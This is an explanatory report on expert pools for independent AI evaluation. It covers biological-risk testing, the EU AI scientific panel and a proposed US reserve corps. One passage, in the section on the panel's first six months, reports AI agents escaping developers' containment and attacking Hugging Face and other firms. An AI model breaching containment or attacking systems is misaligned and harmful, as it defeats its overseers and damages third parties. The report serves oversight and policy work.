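# Shared and publicly funded pools of domain experts for independent AI evaluation

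## What domain experts do in an AI evaluation and what a pool would change

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or helps people do. Developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models, run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes and non-profit research groups also run them. Many of the tests deal with dangers outside computing, such as whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen or shut down a power station. Designing and judging these tests requires domain experts, who specialize in a field other than AI, such as virology, chemistry or industrial control systems. They are scarce, and developers want their time as much as outside evaluators do. One proposed remedy is an expert pool, a standing list of selected specialists from which a public body, a consortium or an evaluator can appoint people to a task.

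How much a pool would change depends on how much of an evaluation needs a specialist. Biological risk is a good example because evaluators have published a fair amount about how they test for it.

### The steps of a biological-risk evaluation

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological test, from the threat it addresses to what its result means. The checklist, which 23 outside experts commented on, also outlines the work involved in such a test.

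The work begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what route, and which ability of the AI model would help them. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen, and poor laboratory technique is a major obstacle. The rest of the evaluation depends on that last assumption. If obtaining materials were the real obstacle, a model that troubleshoots experiments would add much less danger. An AI engineer has no way of telling which it is, whereas a biosecurity specialist has some basis for a tentative view. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts biology with cybersecurity, where analysts can draw on breach reports and databases of known vulnerabilities. Deliberate biological attacks are so few and so unlike one another that specialists' judgement has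 to replace data. Software is of little help at this step because there is no answer key for choosing a threat.

Experts then help write the tasks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one widely used kind of test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions written and reviewed by PhD-level specialists. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it picks every true one and no false one. For questions that need a written answer, somebody also has to write a marking scheme. OpenAI designed its questions and schemes with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy it chose for its experience with dangerous agents in national-security work, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Specialists know which details decide whether an experiment works, and they can spot a wrong answer key. Once the key is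 correct, software can mark every later attempt at a multiple-choice test, so specialists are needed mostly at the start.

A model's score means little without a human baseline, the score of people who know the field. Only specialists can provide this baseline, because it measures their own performance. Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, had 12 independent biologists answer 52 questions for OpenAI. All held a relevant PhD and had spent at least a year in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and let them use any resource except AI models and colleagues. At that pace, one expert would need 50 to 100 hours to answer a 200-question test, and a usable baseline needs several answers per question.

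Engineers do most of the elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. They adjust prompts, give the model tools and switch off its tendency to refuse. Small technical details can distort a result. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the scoring software treat clear answers as missing. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a refusal scored zero, so a model that refused could appear to lack the knowledge. A biologist adds follow-up questions, noticing when an answer is nearly right and asking for the missing piece.

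Grading is the most automated part of the experts' work. McCaslin and colleagues consider expert grading slow and expensive, but often the most credible method for complicated tasks. Reflection AI used a jury of three AI models to grade free-text answers. OpenAI used one of its own models, compared the model's grades with those of a single biosecurity expert, and revised the marking scheme on that expert's advice. Such checks matter because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, AI graders can give higher marks to answers from their own model family. Even with these checks, automation saves experts a lot of work. In a worked example in STREAM, three microbiologists regrade 192 of 1,920 answers and software grades the rest.

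Domain experts also help judge what a test result means for the world. In a Delphi study, they make separate estimates, compare reasons and then revise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this method to turn test scores into estimates of how much a model helps an attacker. Experienced forecasters question the specialists' reasoning, and a parallel study uses AI models as the experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared such simulated panels with human ones on cybersecurity risks. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 12.8 percentage points on average and tended to be higher, but they ranked the tasks in the same order of risk. This is encouraging for cybersecurity but carries over poorly to biology, where nobody can check either panel against events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop record, similarly concludes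 that human domain experts give the most valid estimates but are scarce, that simulated experts look promising, and that calibration against real outcomes is unsolved.

### A trial that needed specialists throughout

Question-and-answer tests can't show how well people would do a task with a model's help, however well the answers are graded. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in Hindustan Times, reports that some three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on their portions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 laboratory troubleshooting questions, while the latest AI models scored 55% to 61% unaided. Those scores don't mean that a beginner with such a model can do virology. To find out, evaluators run an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it.

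In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest study of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using non-hazardous materials. They received objectives, a working laboratory and an inventory that included reagents they did not need, but no instruction beyond safety rules and a short course on using AI.

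The main measure was completion of three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better at cell culture, 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on it. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence about smaller effects or newer models.

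The specialist labour behind this result was considerable:

- An advisory board of ten, which included biosecurity, virology and national-security experts, commented on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.
- An independent statistician carried out the randomisation.
- Three adjudicators, who did not know which group anyone belonged to, decided which participants had kept to the protocol closely enough to count in a supporting analysis.
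- Laboratory staff measured cell survival, verified DNA sequences and quantified virus samples, also without knowing the groups.
- A biosafety committee and staff from several research organisations and six developers helped as well.

A pool could have supplied the board, the adjudicators and the statistician, who work in short stretches, but hardly the laboratory or the people who ran it five days a week.

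After the trial ended, experts at RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, analysed the participants' transcripts. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so novices were held back by more than a lack of hands-on skill. Novices had trouble recognising the errors, and an engineer reading the same transcripts would have had trouble too.

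The trial also showed that specialists can predict results poorly. Before it began, a panel of subject-matter experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The prediction for the internet group was nearly double the true rate, and the one for the AI group was about five times the true rate. Experts had also expected beginners to find cell culture hard, but more than half of the beginners managed it. Better access to experts is therefore more likely to improve the design of tests than to improve predictions made without testing.

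### How evaluators find experts today

Developers hire specialists directly, as OpenAI did for its baselines and marking schemes. Their demand for specialists is growing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all increasing their biological-risk testing, The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Expert networks and data companies also supply specialists at commercial rates. Hong and colleagues thank two such firms, Handshake and Scale AI, among the companies that helped with recruitment, training and other operations.

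Evaluation organisations such as SecureBio and Active Site employ specialists or have access to them, and such organisations sometimes form consortia. One led by the research group FAR.AI is working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the EU AI Act. Governments also employ some experts themselves, notably at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body.

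These routes lead to a small group of people. SecureBio developed the virology test, and its staff co-wrote STREAM and the study by Zhang and colleagues. It also helped design the Active Site trial and analysed the transcripts, and one of the trial's three adjudicators was a SecureBio researcher. Zhang worked at Scale AI when the novice study appeared and moved to OpenAI in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, part-funded the Active Site trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design. An evaluator who quickly needs a virologist with no link to a developer may therefore have few people to ask, though none of this shows that anyone distorted a result.

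Tight deadlines make the shortage worse. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense pressure to meet commercial release schedules. An evaluator who starts looking for a specialist only after receiving the model loses part of the testing period to the search.

A pool is meant to find and vet experts before an evaluation begins, and to take the choice of expert away from the company being tested. It would not train new virologists, so in the short run it can only make existing ones easier to reach or draw some of their hours away from other work. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) foresaw the same difficulty for a proposed EU taskforce on evaluation standards, which they said might pay less than industry, exclude people with industry ties and hire too slowly.

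### Four choices that define a pool

Proposals for a pool differ widely in who selects the members, who assigns them to tasks, who pays them, and who may call on them. Existing arrangements already settle these questions, usually without anyone having asked them.

| Source of experts | Who selects | Who assigns | Who pays | Who may call on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contractors | The developer | The developer | The developer | That developer |
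| Commercial network | The network, then its client | The client | The client | Any client the network accepts, developers included |
| Evaluation organisation | The organisation | The organisation | Its funders and clients | The organisation and its partners |
| Government staff | The agency | The agency | The public | The agency |

Selection rules determine who counts as an expert and which ties to a developer disqualify someone. Assignment matters as much, because a balanced list gives little protection if the company being evaluated can choose the expert. Payment affects both experts' independence and whether busy experts agree to take part. Whether the pool is shared depends on who has the right to call on its members. A list controlled by one ministry does not help an evaluator in another country, and a list open to everyone needs a rule for allocating experts when two developers release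 models in the same week.

These choices don't determine whether members test models or advise on evaluations. Testers design tasks, try to draw out dangerous abilities, or grade the model's responses. They may need a version of the model without its safeguards, a secure place to use it and several clear days. Advisers comment on methods or interpret results that others have produced, often working from documents and meetings alone.

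EU law separates the roles of evaluator and adviser. As Paskov and colleagues explain, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts acting on its behalf. Article 68 creates the scientific panel, and the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists mainly advisory tasks for it. The same virologist could serve in both roles, but a contract, confidentiality declaration and travel allowance designed for meetings will not be enough for her to work with an unreleased model in a laboratory.

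## The case for a public panel of appointed experts

The EU appointed a public panel of this kind, its scientific panel, in June 2026. The panel has 60 members, a mandate in the AI Act and a secretariat run by the Commission. It is a working example of the strengths and limits of appointing experts by law.

The first argument for a public panel is that it takes the choice of expert away from the developer. When a developer hires a virologist to grade its tests, outsiders often can't learn who she is, why the company picked her or what other work it pays her for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets out how the panel works, requires the secretariat to publish every member's name, CV and declaration of interests. The Commission assigns experts to tasks after consulting the panel's chair, so a developer can dispute an expert's conclusions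 but can't replace her with someone more agreeable.

Panel members also have a legal duty and a power that a contractor lacks. *Article 68*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone while doing the panel's work. They can prepare a formal warning about a model without being asked, and if the panel adopts it, the AI Office must decide how to respond. A consultant who finds something alarming can tell her client, but her contract may stop her from telling anyone else.

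Member states also save by sharing experts. Besides the AI Office, the panel serves the national market surveillance authorities, which check many of the AI products on sale in their countries. Few of the 27 member states could justify employing a specialist in radiological weapons for an occasional AI case. With a common panel, Malta can consult the same specialist as Germany, and one secretariat checks her for conflicts of interest.

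The EU already handles food safety in a similar way. The European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA's) *External experts* says that panels and a committee of outside toxicologists, microbiologists, veterinary scientists and others carry out most of the agency's scientific work. Food Safety Magazine's *EFSA appoints 180 new experts to scientific panels for 5-year term* reports that EFSA had 40% more candidates for the 2024–2029 term than in 2017, so public appointments can attract busy specialists. But EFSA has 11 panels, each with its own subject, such as food enzymes or food contact materials. The AI panel has a single group for all its subjects, with a third as many experts as EFSA appointed.

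### How the panel takes on work

Very small teams do most of the panel's work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur to lead and two contributors. It considers their expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns, and it consults members before appointing them. The Commission pays people in these roles for tasks the AI Office has requested, and other members receive only their expenses. With three people per task and nobody working on more than one, the panel could handle 20 tasks at once.

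A national authority that wants help applies to the AI Office rather than to the experts. It must state its purpose, connect the request to its market surveillance work under the Act, and show that the request is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office then considers how much capacity the panel has and whether other countries would still get fair access. It has two weeks to decide from the day the request is complete, so asking the authority for further details postpones the deadline. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

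The two-week limit applies only to the decision. The regulation sets no deadline for the experts' answer and leaves timelines to the panel's rules of procedure. An authority dealing with a dangerous product could get approval within two weeks and still wait months for advice.

Under Article 69 of the AI Act, member states have the right to call on the panel's experts but may have to pay fees. The article leaves the level and structure of those fees to the implementing regulation, which contains no fee schedule, so authorities have no fee to budget for. This helps small countries, which might not ask for help if they had to pay even a modest fee. It also leaves the AI Office's test of necessity as the only check on trivial requests.

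Panel members may need information that only a developer has, but they can't demand it directly. The rapporteur for a task needs the support of a third of the panel, which is 20 members when all seats are filled. They must then show the AI Office that they can't complete the task without the information and are asking for no more than they need. The AI Office has two weeks to decide and must take trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can send the developer a request under Article 91. Only the rapporteur and contributors may see the reply, for a limited time and under confidentiality rules, so most of the members who supported the request can't see it.

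The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office under Article 90. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users. The developer of a designated model has extra duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity measures.

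An alert needs a simple majority of the members, so at least 31 votes on a full panel. It must identify the developer's contact point and set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require the developer to act. If it decides to act, a rapporteur and two contributors advise it, and it informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, before taking any of these steps. Otherwise it closes the alert. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for assistance, but not when it closes an alert.

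The majority rule makes frivolous alerts unlikely, and even a frivolous alert could damage a company. But it also means that three biosecurity specialists who see a danger in a model must persuade 28 colleagues, most of whom work in other fields, without showing them any confidential documents the specialists obtained for a task. A lower threshold for alerts within a specialist's own field would be worth considering, though the AI Office would then have to deal with more false alarms.

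Panel members can also test models. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 92(2) lets the Commission appoint independent experts for this, from the panel or from elsewhere. If it chooses a panel member, it must check whether the evaluation could bias the member's current work for the panel, and if so give that panel work to someone else.

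### Nationality rules and expertise

The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member and may have no more than three. Where two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the underrepresented gender. Suitable candidates who are not appointed go on a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's term. Under the regulation, this list is used only to replace members who leave early, so it does not increase the size of the panel.

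Critics of the quotas worry that they keep out better-qualified people. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, made this argument in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* before the Commission had chosen anyone. He wrote that member states had pressed the Commission to include quotas, and could do so because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have someone ready to advise on the most advanced models. He also thought earlier EU expert groups had too many AI generalists, and wanted people with direct experience of testing models from outside the leading companies.

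The European Commission's published list gives each member's nationality, which allows a rough check. Of the 60 members, 49 come from the EEA, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include two each from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every EEA country except Liechtenstein has a member. Seven have the maximum of three, and 16 have only one.

The one-per-country rule can have affected at most those 16 seats, since a country with two or three members has more than the rule requires. The actual number is probably much lower. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the panel's chair, is its only Irish member, and the Commission would very likely have chosen him without a quota. The upper limits may matter more. Seven countries could have no more members, however good their remaining candidates were, and there was room for only one more person from outside the EEA. Zenner says there were hundreds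 of applicants, so these limits probably excluded some strong candidates, although the list can't show how many.

The rules also allocate places by nationality rather than workplace. The University of Cambridge names three panel members from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, all of whom fill EEA places as Irish, Italian and Spanish nationals. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* announces three more members, from Egypt, Ukraine and China, who count towards the 12 places for non-EEA nationals although the institute is in Germany. Allocating places by nationality limits the loss of expertise, because the Commission can recruit Europeans from wherever the best work is done, but it does little to spread membership across institutions. Two former members of the Cambridge centre also joined, so one British research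 centre has links to five of the 60 panel members.

Zenner got at least part of what he wanted. The panel's members include Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organisations test models and are separate from the large developers. Under the regulation, the Commission may also leave a country without a member if that country has no suitable applicant, or if the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. It has said that it will review the limit of 60 based on experience. So the quotas are a drawback but not a decisive argument against a panel, especially as national governments might not have agreed to share one on which they had no place.

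### How few domain experts the panel needs to have

For evaluations of biological or chemical risk, the selection criteria are a bigger problem than the quotas. Article 68 requires members to have expertise "in the field of AI". The implementing regulation also accepts other expertise relevant to enforcing the Act. But the European Commission's call for applicants asked for both a PhD or equivalent experience and proven scientific impact on AI research or the study of AI's effects. A virologist with 20 years in a high-containment laboratory and no work on AI would not have qualified.

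The call listed eight areas of expertise, and candidates had to show competence in at least one. Five concern AI itself: evaluation, risk assessment, technical safeguards, risks that emerge from a model's own behaviour, and the measurement of computing power. Two cover cyberattacks and the security of developers' own systems. The eighth combines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with manipulation, loss of control, discrimination and several other subjects, so the Commission could have filled that area without appointing a chemist.

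The panel includes some domain experts. Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu are physicians who work on biosecurity, and Vincent Lenders and Haralambos Mouratidis specialise in cybersecurity. The membership list isn't broken down by specialism, but the European Commission describes all 60 members as AI experts and says most work in universities. Its press release on the appointments, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), lists their experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, but doesn't mention biology, chemistry or nuclear science. Members from outside AI research include lawyers and ethicists. An AI regulator needs their knowledge, but they can't tell whether a protocol for growing a virus would work.

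The panel's size is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. If Nelson and Pannu were its only biosecurity specialists, it could not staff a three-person task on pathogens with biosecurity specialists alone. A conflict of interest or a busy month could leave only one of them available. An AI researcher can usefully take the third place, since a biological evaluation also raises questions about prompts, tools and scoring, but staffing two such tasks at once would still be difficult.

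One remedy is a hearing to gather outside evidence, which the chair can have the secretariat organise if at least three members ask. But the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a hearing is a bad place to discuss which laboratory step a model helps with. A better remedy would be to change the next call so that specialists in dangerous fields can qualify without a record in AI. The implementing regulation seems to allow this, but the wording of Article 68 makes its legality less certain. Testers from outside the panel face the same difficulty, because Article 92(2) requires them to meet the Article 68 criteria too.

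### The first six months

The panel took a long time to set up. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and the panel's rules in March 2025. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the members eight and a half months later, on 1 June 2026. No evaluator facing a release date could wait that long, but a standing panel goes through this only once per term, and replacements from the reserve list should arrive faster.

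The panel's first urgent business was a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their developers' control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called a special meeting on 9 October 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, she cited incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as well as companies and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. The European Commission says the panel also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

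According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office afterwards sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the panel contributed questions. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Punto Informatico adds that the requests also covered external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

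This episode is modest evidence in the panel's favour. Within weeks of an emergency meeting, independent scientists had helped shape what a regulator asked two of the largest developers. Without a panel, the regulator would have had to find those scientists first. However, the AI Office could have sent the requests without them, and it isn't public which questions came from the panel or whether they produced any new information. AI researchers also know the subject well, so the episode hardly tested the panel's access to other specialists.

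It also exposed a legal limit that experts cannot remove. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. If the courts reject the Commission's reading, it may have no power to demand answers about some of the incidents that worry the panel most.

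The panel first met in person at its second regular meeting, on 23 November, when almost a quarter of its members' two-year term had passed. In the morning the AI Office described its first enforcement actions and the work it needed scientific advice on, and invited members to suggest other topics. In the afternoon the panel discussed the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social effects, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

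Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no opinion, qualified alert or model evaluation by the panel. The lack of an alert about the escaped agents is understandable, since the Commission already knew about them, but it raises the question of when the panel would be the first to know of a danger. Members are most likely to spot an unfamiliar danger if they have tested a model themselves, and membership alone doesn't give them access to one.

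### Advising and testing

One fair objection is that a panel that mostly advises does not supply what evaluators are short of. An adviser who reads a developer's report sees only the tests the developer chose to run. If nobody asked the model the right follow-up questions, the report will look reassuring, and an expert reading it may not notice that they are missing.

Defenders of the panel have two good replies. The first is that advice can have a wider effect than testing. An expert who helps the AI Office decide what counts as an adequate biological test influences every developer that has to pass it, whereas one who grades answers improves a single evaluation. EFSA's panels owe much of their influence to judging studies that others carried out. The second reply is that Article 92(2) already allows panel members to test models, so the EU could use them that way without a new law.

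The second reply is weaker than it seems. The regulation provides for meetings, hearings and secure access to documents, but not for a laboratory or a place to run an unreleased model. Most members also have university jobs.

The AI Office seems to expect much of the testing to come from elsewhere. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers a workshop the Office held on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. Some member states also want more independent evaluation. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which draws on reporting by Politico, says that Hungary proposed a team of independent evaluators, vetted and security-cleared in advance, in a document from October 2026. Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needs an independent capacity to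 evaluate the most advanced models. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that Hungary has also suggested placing external evaluators inside AI laboratories. The panel already existed when these governments asked for testers, which suggests that they see it as a partial answer at best.

### A taskforce for evaluation standards

In 2024, before the Commission had written the panel's rules, Paskov and colleagues proposed a taskforce with a role between advising and testing. Its members would be vetted independent researchers who keep evaluation standards up to date and check whether evaluators meet them. The taskforce could sit inside the scientific panel or the Advisory Forum, another body created by the AI Act. The choice would affect who could join, because the panel excludes people who work for developers, while the forum admits industry experts and gives permanent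 seats to the European standards organisations.

The standards would serve four aims:

- *Internal validity* means that a result reflects the model's abilities rather than a flaw in the test, such as a sample that is too small or a question whose phrasing changes the score.
- *External validity* means that the result says something about behaviour outside the test. Meta, for example, tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users who cheaply remove its safeguards.
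- *Reproducibility* means that the same data, code and conditions give a consistent result.
- *Portability* means that another organisation can run the test on its own equipment without rebuilding it.

The taskforce would maintain a list of systemic risks and describe an experiment that would show each one is present. It would approve outside evaluators and review their fitness periodically, perhaps every year. It would also audit evaluations by developers, outside groups and the AI Office, before and after a model's release. This work would require far more access than panel members have now. Paskov and colleagues wanted developers to commit to providing model responses, training details, versions without safety restrictions and the ability to fine-tune a model (train it further). To protect trade secrets, some work could take place in secure rooms on a developer's premises.

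Much of this would fit within the existing law. The paper assigns one of the panel's Article 68 tasks, developing evaluation tools and methods, to the taskforce, and leaves classification advice and support for national authorities with the panel. The two would work closely together on alerts. The panel's current way of working fits the proposal less well. The regulation provides for a rapporteur and two contributors on each task, but keeping standards current in a fast-moving field is ongoing work and too much for three part-time people. A standing subgroup of perhaps ten members would be more realistic, if the panel's rules of procedure could provide for one.

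Paskov and colleagues also describe how the taskforce could do harm. Extra procedures might discourage new evaluators when there are already too few, and people might take published standards as a sign that the risks are under control. The second danger seems greater for biological tests than for most others, because a test can have a large sample, shared code and perfectly consistent scores and still measure the wrong obstacle to making a weapon.

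Their standards for external validity address this by calling for domain experts to help design evaluations. Where experts probe a model for dangerous abilities, the evaluator should record how it found and vetted them, how long they had with the model and what access they received. The panel could recommend this record-keeping rule now, under its existing task of developing evaluation methods. It would not need a laboratory or access to a model to do so, and the AI Office could then see which biological tests involved a qualified biologist.

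## The case for a reserve called up when needed

A panel with a fixed membership suits steady work, such as keeping test methods up to date, but demand for specialists to test models is less steady. An evaluator may have no use for a virologist for months and then want four in the same fortnight because two developers are about to release models. A reserve corps suits this pattern better. Its members keep their ordinary jobs, go through vetting in advance, and work for the government for days or weeks at a time when called up. Hungary's proposal for a team of pre-cleared evaluators comes close to this, but the most detailed plan comes from the United States.

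A reserve makes most sense for specialities that an agency rarely needs. Suppose a testing centre needs experts in 20 such fields, from aerosol physics to the control of power grids, for 15 days a year each. That is 300 days of work, less than a year and a half for one employee, but no single employee could cover all 20 fields. Without a reserve, the centre would have to hire 20 people and find them other work for most of the year, or do without their expertise. With a reserve, it would pay only for the 300 days and the cost of vetting and training the members.

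Specialists who stay in their jobs keep their knowledge current. A virologist who runs a laboratory knows which steps have become easier since last year, and so can judge how much a model's advice would help a beginner. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues make a similar point about AI researchers in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. They argue that because AI changes so fast, most people with current knowledge work outside government, close to the newest models. They also doubt that federal budgets and pay ceilings would let agencies employ hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries.

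The US federal government has had a net loss of about 16,700 technology workers under the Trump administration, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). These losses make a US reserve more necessary but also harder to run, because agencies have fewer people who can brief reservists, check their work and act on it.

### Temporary routes that already exist

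The US government already has ways to bring in outsiders for short periods. O'Brien and colleagues compare the three they consider most useful in an emergency. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets a university or non-profit organisation lend someone to a federal agency. Expert and consultant appointments let an agency take on a specialist from anywhere, including a company. Schedule A is a set of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring process.

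| Route | Who can join | Who pays | Main limits | Time to arrange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA | Staff of universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres, after 90 days with that employer | The agency, the employer or both | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | Three to six months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | The agency, up to a base rate of about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the expert waives pay | No work that the agency's regular employees do, and no filling in for missing staff | Possibly short, but internal reviews can cause delays |
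| Schedule A | Usually anyone, though one exception covers university faculty only | The agency | 60 days in any 12 months for a "critical hiring need", 130 working days a year for faculty | Weeks or months |

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that all three existing routes are too slow for a crisis in which days matter, and say that hiring routinely takes three to six months. The best evidence for that figure is about the IPA and comes from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on improving the federal government. The Partnership thinks Schedule A probably takes about as long. But O'Brien and colleagues also think an agency could make a critical-need appointment within days or a couple of weeks, so the law doesn't always require the delay. They give no average for expert appointments.

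Much of the delay is administrative. Before an agency can borrow someone under the IPA, it must certify that the lending organisation is eligible, which it can't do until it has a particular person in mind. Lawyers on both sides then negotiate the agreement. For an expert appointment, the agency has to check that the role doesn't duplicate an employee's job. After the paperwork, building passes, computers and accounts normally take a few more weeks, and a security clearance can take much longer. Hiring offices are often short of staff and may not know how to judge an AI researcher who has no advanced degree. At the Federal Trade Commission, which had nine unpaid experts and consultants in the 2021 financial year, the inspector general found no documented process for identifying or recruiting them.

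An agency can do nearly all of this work before it needs a specialist. All three routes allow people to work intermittently, so an agency could appoint a specialist, obtain her clearance and leave her in her own job until it has a task for her. O'Brien and colleagues call this "zero-hour" status. A testing centre that planned ahead could build a small reserve of its own under existing law.

An agency could also prepare by agreeing contracts in advance with organisations that employ AI and security specialists. The Federal Emergency Management Agency agrees terms with suppliers before disasters, then orders goods and services as it needs them. Setting up such a contract usually takes several months or more, but each later order takes a few weeks, or at most a month or two. That is slow for an emergency but might be acceptable for a test, if the developer gave the evaluator enough notice of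 a release.

### How the National AI Reserve Corps would work

A small reserve in each agency could leave agencies competing for the same few people. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose a single National AI Reserve Corps for the whole federal government. It is one of six recommendations. The others are:

- an inventory of the AI security experts that agencies already employ
- more contracts that agencies can redirect or activate in a crisis
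- a new hiring authority, or an IPA open to companies
- faster and more consistent security clearances
- hiring offices with more staff and more technical knowledge

They think the corps is the only one of the six that might be enough by itself.

A programme office, perhaps led by a National AI Incident Coordinator, would recruit members by skill. It would look in companies, universities, federally funded research centres and non-profit organisations, and among independent researchers. O'Brien and colleagues sort the people they want into eight groups, including model evaluation, hardware engineering and data forensics. None of the eight is a science such as virology or chemistry, although one of the crises they describe is the use of a model to design biological agents. They do ask agencies to record which of their staff know about both AI and biosecurity, but a reserve recruited from the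 eight groups would probably be as short of biologists and chemists as the EU's scientific panel.

O'Brien and colleagues consider four possible homes for the programme office and don't choose between them. The White House would attract good candidates, but a new president could easily close the office. The Department of Energy has scientists and long experience working with outside laboratories, though emergencies are not its main business. The Department of Homeland Security handles emergencies and already runs a Surge Capacity Force, but several researchers at leading AI companies told O'Brien and colleagues that they would be less willing to work for it. The fourth option is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (called CAISI until autumn 2026). CAISSI knows the models well, but it is small and already busy,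 and has little experience of crises.

The office would obtain members' clearances as soon as it selected them. It would then train them, perhaps twice a year, in technical crisis simulations alongside the agencies they would be helping. Former officials warned O'Brien and colleagues that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from different institutions and don't know one another or the government's chain of command. Holding the exercises around major AI conferences would save many members a trip.

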